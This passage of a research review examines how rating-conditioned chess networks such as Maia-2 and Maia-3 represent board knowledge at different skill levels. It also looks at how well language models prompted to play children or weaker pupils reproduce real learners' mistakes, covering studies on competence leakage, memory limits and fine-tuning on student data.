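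Jiao and colleagues wrote a program to label 172 yes-or-no facts about the board, which they call concepts. Of these, 128 concern a single square, such as whether d5 holds an enemy piece with more attackers than defenders. The rest cover forks (attacks on two pieces at once), pins, threats to kings and queens, and features such as open files. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the high-rating move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rating move did not.

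They trained a probe for every concept at every rating, after each of the two transformer blocks. Half of the positions for each probe contained the concept, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second, and a typical concept's accuracy varied by only about 0.6 percentage points across ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating still scored about 93% on states from the lowest, so the network represents the concepts in much the same way across ratings.

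This is good evidence that a low rating doesn't erase the 172 concepts, but the design of Maia-2 makes that result less surprising. The encoder processes the board before the rating enters, and each transformer block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Facts the encoder has worked out should therefore survive unless the blocks cancel them. Some of the 96% may also reflect how easy the facts are to compute from the board. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked for this in another chess network by also running their probes on an untrained version, and the same comparison would help here.

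However, Tang and colleagues had earlier found that, after the transformer blocks, their probes recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position better at high ratings than at low ones. For simpler facts, such as whether the player has two bishops or can capture the enemy queen, the rating made no difference, which agrees with the later study. Jiao and colleagues left out overall evaluations because they wanted facts that a program could label from the current board without searching ahead.

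So a low rating does weaken some information. The two sets of results are consistent if the network keeps the basic facts at every rating but weighs them differently when it evaluates a position. In that case, whether a low rating removes knowledge or changes its use is partly a matter of definition, because a judgement of who is winning is also a kind of knowledge. A less interesting explanation is that an accurate evaluation may be less useful to the network at low ratings. Maia-2 also learns to predict who will win the game, and an advantage on the board probably predicts the winner less well when both players blunder often.

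### Retraining the output layer

Jiao and colleagues next tested whether the low-rating state contains enough information to find the best move. They retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters, and froze the rest of the network. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using positions where the concept was present and the best move dealt with it but the model's move at the lowest rating setting did not. The training target was the best move, whatever the rating.

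On new positions of the same type, accuracy in the band below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The 14.4% is the average of 0% at the setting below 1100, which the selection guarantees, and about 29% at the 1100 to 1199 setting. The frozen part of the network produced exactly the same states as before, so those states must already have contained the information behind the better moves.

Jiao and colleagues also trained output layers only on states from the highest rating setting, and these layers still reached 80.0% in the lowest band.

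Both versions learned from correct moves, so they show what an experimenter who has the answers can extract from the state. The choice of positions also allows a shortcut. Suppose the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on d5. In every training and test position for that concept, the best move deals with that piece, often by capturing it. An output layer that learned to favour captures on d5 would improve a lot without getting better at judging when to capture. Training on the highest setting doesn't rule this out, because the original output layer already chose the right move in all of those examples. Further training could only strengthen its existing preferences.

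Jiao and colleagues tested each trained layer on positions selected for other concepts, where it did worse on average than the original layer in every rating band from 1200 upwards. They conclude that each layer had learned to use its own concept, and that they had not simply trained a stronger player. However, a layer that had just learned to favour captures on d5 would also do worse on those positions. A better test would use positions where the concept is present but the best move is unrelated to it.

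### Amplifying the relevant features

*Feature steering* changes the network's internal state while it runs, without retraining it. Jiao and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of numbers as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. It rewrote 1,024 numbers from the second transformer block as 16,384 features. For each concept, they found the features that best distinguished positions with the concept from positions without it. They multiplied the activity of up to 20 of these features by a factor of 2 to 20, converted the result back into 1,024 numbers and let the network choose its move. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

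The table shows how often each version picked the best move:

| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

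Steering with random features barely helped, so disturbing the network isn't enough to improve its moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) points out that a probe may find information that the network doesn't use to choose its move. Steering gives evidence that the network does use it, because amplifying the relevant features changed the move, usually towards one that dealt with the concept. At settings where the original network still got a position wrong, its moves ignored the concept 93.7% of the time, compared with 48.6% after steering.

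Steering raised the probes' accuracy by an average of 0.86 percentage points, and Jiao and colleagues count a change of less than one point as practically none. But they again used the correct moves, this time to choose how many features to amplify and by how much for each concept and rating. They also had to know which concept mattered in the position, and weak players may struggle because they don't know what to look for.

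Together, the tests suggest that a low rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses basic facts about the board. They don't show where this change happens. The output layer is the same at every rating, so the rating must alter the model's internal state in a way that affects the move, even though the 172 probes detect little difference. Jiao and colleagues say other mechanisms may also contribute.

The choice of positions also limits the conclusion, because the tests include only positions that Maia-2 solves at its highest setting. In positions that it gets wrong at every rating, the network may lack the necessary information. The tests therefore can't explain why imitators such as Allie fall short of strong human players at high settings.

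### Deeper layers at higher ratings

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied where computation happens in the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, which has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. He varied the rating from 700 to 2500, and at each rating he switched off one head at a time and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by the size of its effect.

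For example, suppose only two heads matter, one in layer 2 with an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 5 with an effect of 0.2. The average depth is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 2.75. If the deeper head's effect grows to 0.8 at a higher rating, the average rises to 3.71, even though the shallower head's effect hasn't changed.

Litman's main test used moves that fork the enemy king and queen. To keep the comparison fair, he reported results for positions where the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating. Between 700 and 2500, the average depth increased by about 0.5 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, and by 0.88 layers for forks by knights. It rose at each of the 18 rating steps.

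He found that individual heads show a pattern like the one in the example. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as important for knight forks as the rating rose, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect of all heads. The head in layer 5 seems to follow the squares a knight can reach.

The study shows that Maia-3 uses heads in deeper layers when given a higher rating, but it doesn't show that these heads calculate further ahead or make the model stronger. Litman compares the extra depth to a finding that expert human players plan more deeply, but the depth here is measured in layers, not moves. The average depth also increased for quiet moves that threaten nothing and for outright blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose. It did not increase more for checkmates in three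 moves than for checkmates in one.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Litman's results are compatible with those of Jiao and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Probes show what information the network's state contains, while switching off heads shows which parts of the network affect a move's score. A network could represent the same basic facts at every rating but process them with different heads. The layer-2 head's steady contribution fits this description well.

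The conflict would be real if the deeper heads compute something new, such as which knight move would create a fork, but fail to compute it at low ratings. The state would then lack that information. Jiao and colleagues' probes would not have detected this, because their fork concepts cover only whether a piece is already attacking two others, and Litman's forks are still one move away.

Maia-3's network also differs from Maia-2's, whose encoder can't respond to the ratings. Monroe and colleagues explain that Maia-3 attaches the ratings to every square of the board at the input, so all eight layers can respond to them. Running the 172 probes on every layer of Maia-3 would therefore be a harder test of the idea that a low rating leaves basic knowledge intact. Probing for facts about future moves would be more informative still.

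### Planning

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the network inside the chess engine Leela represents later moves of the best line without running a separate search, and that these representations affect the move it picks. Jiao and colleagues did not test whether Maia-2 also represents later moves, or whether a low rating stops it from doing so.

Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela can look ahead successfully and still choose the wrong move. They decoded a move from each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the solution but the final output was wrong. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The signs of look-ahead were still similar to those in puzzles it solved. When they steered the network to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7%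 of these puzzles. Late layers apparently favour safe moves strongly enough to override a correct calculation, much as late layers in GPT-J overrode correct answers after the model was shown false examples.

Leela has no rating input, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that a network can miss a tactic even when its look-ahead works. Current evidence doesn't show whether Maia-2, when it misses a tactic at a low rating, computes the right continuation and overrides it or never computes it.

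### Language models

The closest experiments with language models concern what a character believes, not how skilled it is. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used probes trained to tell true statements from false ones to score false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised the score of these claims by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14.2% of the time when challenged. A more intensive form of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended 62% of the claims. Prompts alone also changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe scores.

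*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much larger changes in Google's Gemma 3. The researchers gave the model a scripted conversation in which it appeared to have made claims about the spiritual power of chakras. Afterwards, a probe for factual answers scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while its scores for general science questions stayed about the same. In a debate where the model played both sides, the scores flipped back and forth with the role. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to role-play and don't think the model's knowledge changed.

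A probe trained in one context can give misleading readings in another. Jiao and colleagues largely ruled this out for Maia-2, because probes trained at one rating remained accurate at the others. They add that a similar study of a language model would need a reliable way to set the model's skill level and a separate measure of its knowledge.

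## Simulated pupils: language models asked to know less

Maia-2 learned to play like a beginner from a large archive of beginners' games, but a language model prompted to answer like a ten-year-old usually gets only an instruction and must infer what a ten-year-old would get wrong.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes several uses for a realistic simulated pupil. Trainee teachers could practise on it without risk to real children, and pupils could learn by teaching it. Developers could use it to generate data for tutoring software, and test designers could use it to estimate how hard a question is. Trials with real pupils are slow and expensive, and raise problems of privacy and consent.

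### Why a lower score isn't enough

Raphael is a simulated third-grader in a teacher-training exercise that Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) describe in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*. He subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in every column, so he thinks 325 − 74 is 351 instead of 251. The same method gives him 150 for 120 − 70, but the right answer for 58 − 23, which needs no borrowing.

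A simulated pupil that made the same number of mistakes as Raphael, but at random, would get the same score. But a trainee teacher could not use it to practise diagnosing his misconception, and a test designer would wrongly conclude from its answers that borrowing does not make a question harder.

Yuan and colleagues therefore set three requirements. The simulated pupil should apply a misconception wherever it is relevant. Its mistakes should follow from its stated gaps in knowledge and stay consistent across similar problems and throughout a conversation. On everything else, it should perform at its assumed level, without expert shortcuts or random errors. Accuracy alone can't verify that a model meets these requirements. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) points out that a model that scores 50% on a skill might be suppressing the skill as intended,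 finding the questions hard, or using a faulty method that sometimes works.

Yuan and colleagues describe a *competence paradox*, the tension that arises when a model trained to be broadly capable is asked to show partial knowledge. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge keeps shaping its answers even when it plays a novice. Xu and colleagues call the resulting failure *competence leakage*, in which the simulated learner shows knowledge or reasoning that the real one would lack.

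### A reading test for fifth-graders

Leakage is easiest to measure when real children have answered the same questions as the model. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough*, used 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to 750 questions about short texts. They told six language models to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader, aged 10 to 11, who may not always answer correctly. For each of 1,198 real pupils, a simulated pupil answered the same questions.

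They compared the two groups' scores with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Who answered | Average accuracy | Distance from the real pupils' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Real pupils | 68.7% | – |
| A second group of real pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
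| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 0.679 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

Every model did far too well, and the more capable OpenAI and Google models were less realistic than the cheaper ones. When Balog and Bakken wrote the whole prompt in Norwegian for two of the models, accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

Measured by the divergence, random guessing came closer to the children than any model did. Guessers' scores are spread out and overlap with those of weaker pupils, while the models' scores bunch together near 100%. The divergence ignores how far apart the scores are when they don't overlap. In average accuracy, guessing was 31 points away from the real pupils, slightly further than any model was.

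Leakage may not explain the whole gap either. The prompt asked for a typical pupil's answer, and most pupils were right on most questions with a single correct option. A simulator that modelled pupils' responses exactly and always gave their most common answer would therefore also score far above the average pupil. For the same reason, ChessFormer outplayed the people whose games it was trained on.

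If this were the whole explanation, the models' few mistakes should fall on the questions that most pupils missed, but they did so only weakly. The rank correlation between a question's difficulty for the models and for the pupils was between 0.15 and 0.29, compared with 0.85 between the two groups of real pupils. However, the models' near-perfect scores leave little variation to correlate.

An earlier study, *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025), tested 11 models on 489 questions from the main national assessment in the United States. Education Week (2025) reports that none of them matched real pupils' performance in grades 4, 8 and 12. When no prompt set the grade, the simulated pupils scored 33 to 40 percentile points above the average pupil in reading. One of the study's prompts told the model to consider whether an average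 pupil would answer correctly and, if not, to give the most likely wrong answer. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would still be too accurate on easy questions, because it would always get a question right if 70% of pupils did.

### Leakage in conversations with teachers

Xu and colleagues studied three simulated pupils whose prompts described their knowledge in detail. The prompt for one pupil, Raphael, listed what he had mastered, described his faulty subtraction method, and included an instruction to return to that method on each new problem even if the teacher explained borrowing. The other two were a first-grader who adds by drawing circles and counting them, and a fifth-grader who insists on testing every property of a mystery powder.

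The data were 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils, with 3,339 utterances by the pupils. Human annotators marked 488 of these, or 14.6%, as inconsistent with the pupil's profile. But Xu and colleagues chose only conversations with at least one such violation, so this figure overstates how often the simulators fail.

| Scenario | Model | Violations / utterances | Violations showing too much knowledge | Violations showing too much self-awareness |
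|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, grade 1 | GPT-4o | 181 / 958 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction, grade 3 | GPT-5.3-chat | 251 / 1,768 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Mystery powder, grade 5 | GPT-5.3-chat | 56 / 613 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

Raphael showed too much knowledge when a teacher asked how many of 325 apples would be left after taking away 30. He said 295, but his method of always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger gives 315. In another conversation, he showed too much self-awareness by explaining that this method was his mistake. The remaining violations included pupils knowing too little, as when Raphael couldn't attempt 120 − 70. In the addition scenario, leakage made up less than half of the violations.

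Xu and colleagues then took cases of leakage from the two GPT-5.3-chat scenarios and gave several models the teacher's question from each case. GPT-5.3-chat broke Raphael's profile 61.7% of the time when given the question alone, and 70% to 90% of the time when also given the earlier conversation, depending on how the researchers presented it. In the science scenario, including the conversation raised the rate from 21.6% to between 33% and 47%.

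They suggest that a conversation makes the model balance keeping the misconception against responding to the teacher. Earlier slips may also encourage later ones, as mistakes in the history did in the running-total experiment. The increase was smallest when the model generated its own side of the conversation instead of continuing from the original pupil's replies, which fits the second explanation.

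More capable models generally leaked less in this test, the opposite of the Norwegian result. The difference in prompts could explain this. Raphael's profile specifies his mistake, so a model that follows instructions better will reproduce it more reliably, whereas the Norwegian prompt's "a typical 10–11 year old" doesn't specify which mistakes to make.

Setting GPT-5.5 to reason at length made leakage slightly more common in conversations. But language models did most of the judging and agreed with a human review on only 81% of a sample, so small differences are uncertain.

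### Evidence that models can play down their abilities

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one task, a boy, Maxi, puts chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out. The parent then asks where Maxi will look. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they know the chocolate is there. From about the age of four, most children realise that Maxi doesn't know it was moved. In the other task, the child finds pencils in a candy box and must say what a twin who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

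Overall, older simulated children answered more accurately and in more complex language, as real children do. Some prompts stated the child's age, others first asked the model to explain child development as an expert, and others began with about 100 lines of a real child's conversation without giving an age. The conversations worked well with GPT-3.5, so a model can infer a child's abilities from how the child talks.

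GPT-4 was often too accurate, though, and usually solved the chocolate task even when simulating a one-year-old. Some replies imitated a young child's speech much better than a young child's reasoning. One simulated one-year-old replied "Cup-cup! Choco!", which sounds like baby talk but names the right place. In another conversation, GPT-4 answered "Cupboard!" as a two-year-old, then added a note explaining why a child of that age would get the question wrong.

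Two other studies also produced realistic results. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, experts compared generated errors with students' own without knowing which were which, and the two were functionally indistinguishable. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues simulated classrooms of pupils with varying ability and used their answers to estimate how hard each mathematics question was. The estimates had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.82 with the difficulty for real pupils. Models that were weaker at mathematics gave better estimates.

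These findings are compatible with strong leakage, because none of the tests requires a complete imitation of a pupil. The chocolate task has one well-known wrong answer, which the model's training data probably describes many times. The model needs knowledge of common mistakes to write one believable Java error, but it doesn't have to keep making the same mistake for a whole conversation. The classroom estimates could correlate well with real difficulty even if every simulated pupil scored far too high.

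### Specifying what the pupil doesn't know

An explicit list of what a pupil knows can greatly change the answers a language model gives when simulating that pupil. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) describes an earlier system that gave a model such a profile and asked it to predict the pupil's answer instead of playing the pupil. The predicted answers were correct 85.2% of the time on topics listed as mastered and 11.0% of the time on those listed as confused. The model clearly used the profile, but 11% may be too low, since real pupils sometimes get questions right by guessing or from partial understanding.

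Balog and Bakken tried limiting the information instead. In their main version, the model reads the text, writes down at most four facts and then answers from those facts alone. In another version, the model picks two facts for each question after seeing the question. They tested two models and compared these versions with two simpler methods. In one method, they told the model it was a below-average reader who answers about two in three questions correctly. In the other, they changed correct answers to wrong ones at random.

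| Method | Llama 3.3 70B: distance | Llama: match in difficulty | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: distance | Gemini: match in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fifth-grade prompt | 0.679 | 0.18 | 0.713 | 0.22 |
| Told to get about two in three right | 0.661 | 0.21 | 0.106 | 0.32 |
| Correct answers changed at random | 0.102 | 0.07 | 0.093 | 0.09 |
| Four facts from the text | 0.093 | 0.30 | 0.086 | 0.30 |
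| Two facts for each question | 0.475 | 0.30 | 0.470 | 0.30 |
| Second group of real pupils | 0.006 | 0.85 | 0.006 | 0.85 |

The match in difficulty is the rank correlation described earlier. With four facts, the simulated scores came much closer to those of real children. But randomly spoiling the answers did almost as well, so a realistic spread of scores is weak evidence that the mistakes are realistic. On difficulty, no method in the table clearly beat guessing, which reached a correlation of 0.32, perhaps because questions with more options are harder for both guessers and pupils.

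Simply asking for two-thirds accuracy worked about as well as the memory limit on Gemini and hardly at all on Llama. The memory limit was more dependable because it takes the information away from the model. That is possible in a reading test, where the answers are in the text. Removing text from Raphael's prompt would not take away borrowing, because the model learned it in training.

### Changing the model or its output

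Another approach is to train on real learners' answers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, first trained a four-billion-parameter model on records from 100 to 200 learners of a subject. They then trained a separate copy on each target learner's own records, which ranged from about 70 records in English writing to 1,000 in chess. The table shows how well the copies matched the learners' responses on new problems:

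| What the simulator had to match | Baseline | Prompted GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess player's next move (30 players) | 45.4% (Maia-2) | 23.2% | 51.5% |
| A pupil's answer to a mathematics question (15 pupils) | 49.2% (untrained model) | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| The mix of errors in a learner's English essays (15 learners) | 0.513 (untrained model) | 0.514 | 0.562 |

The gain over GPT-5.4 was large in chess but small in mathematics, at about 26 of 990 answers. The chess result may have little to do with leakage, since a general-purpose model can also fail to predict a player's move because it is bad at chess.

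Yang and colleagues also measured how often the simulated learner switched to the correct answer after a tutor's help. In mathematics, StudentSim switched 91.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 switched 71.0% of the time. This score doesn't measure realism, because a simulator that always accepted the correction would get 100%, and Xu and colleagues would count many of the same corrections as leakage in Raphael.

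The final test used StudentSim in place of real pupils to train a chess tutor. Experts found no misleading errors in 90.5% of its responses, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with a prompted GPT-5.4. However, only the StudentSim tutor was also penalized during training for describing the board wrongly, which could account for much of the difference.

Guided decoding combines two models while they write. *PS²* (2026) blends a strong model with a weak one trained to make the conceptual and procedural errors that pupils make. If λ is the strong model's share, a linear blend of the scores from which the models compute their probabilities gives

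p(answer) ∝ p_strong(answer)^λ · p_weak(answer)^(1−λ)

Suppose the strong model gives the correct answer a probability of 95% and a typical mistake 5%, while the weak model gives them 10% and 90%. The blend is right 29% of the time at λ = 0.25, 59% at λ = 0.5 and 84% at λ = 0.75, so a developer can set λ to match a real pupil's test score. The mistakes come from the weak model, so they are only as realistic as the errors it was trained on.

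In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) prompts a base model with a first-person life story instead of an instruction. The base model generates the stories in reply to open questions such as "Tell me about yourself", and Kang picks those that fit the people to be simulated. With these stories, base models reproduced the results of opinion surveys more closely than earlier persona methods did. The tests covered opinions, dialogue and behaviour in economic games, so they don't show whether a life story can also limit what a simulated person knows.

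### Post-training or the difficulty of suppressing knowledge

Kang argues that much of the reported failure of simulated people comes from telling an assistant to play a role, because post-training suppresses the variety of human behaviour. Milička and colleagues likewise suspect that post-training made GPT-4 too accurate when it played a young child. Their comparison with GPT-3.5 is weak evidence, since that model was also post-trained and differs from GPT-4 in other ways.

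Yuan and colleagues put more weight on the knowledge itself, which the model can't discard. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* adds that an instruction to ignore a skill may backfire by drawing attention to it. But a model can keep knowledge without leaking it. At its lowest rating, Maia-2 retains many basic facts about the board and still plays a beginner's moves, because it learned from its training data which moves beginners choose.

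A language model may lack that kind of information about children. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better* reports on a study in which models judged how hard questions are for people. On average, their rankings correlated with the real difficulty at below 0.5, and GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.34 against 0.44). This task didn't require the models to hold back any knowledge, so even if suppression worked perfectly, a simulated pupil could be unrealistic because the model misjudges what people find hard.

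As with expert personas, the direct test would be to compare a base model with its post-trained version. The base model might also leak knowledge the pupil lacks. Reading tests on the internet often come with an answer key but rarely with a ten-year-old's attempts, so the most likely continuation of a question may be the correct answer. StudentSim started from a post-trained model and still came closer to real learners after training on their answers, which suggests that a lack of examples of pupils' mistakes is at least part of the problem.
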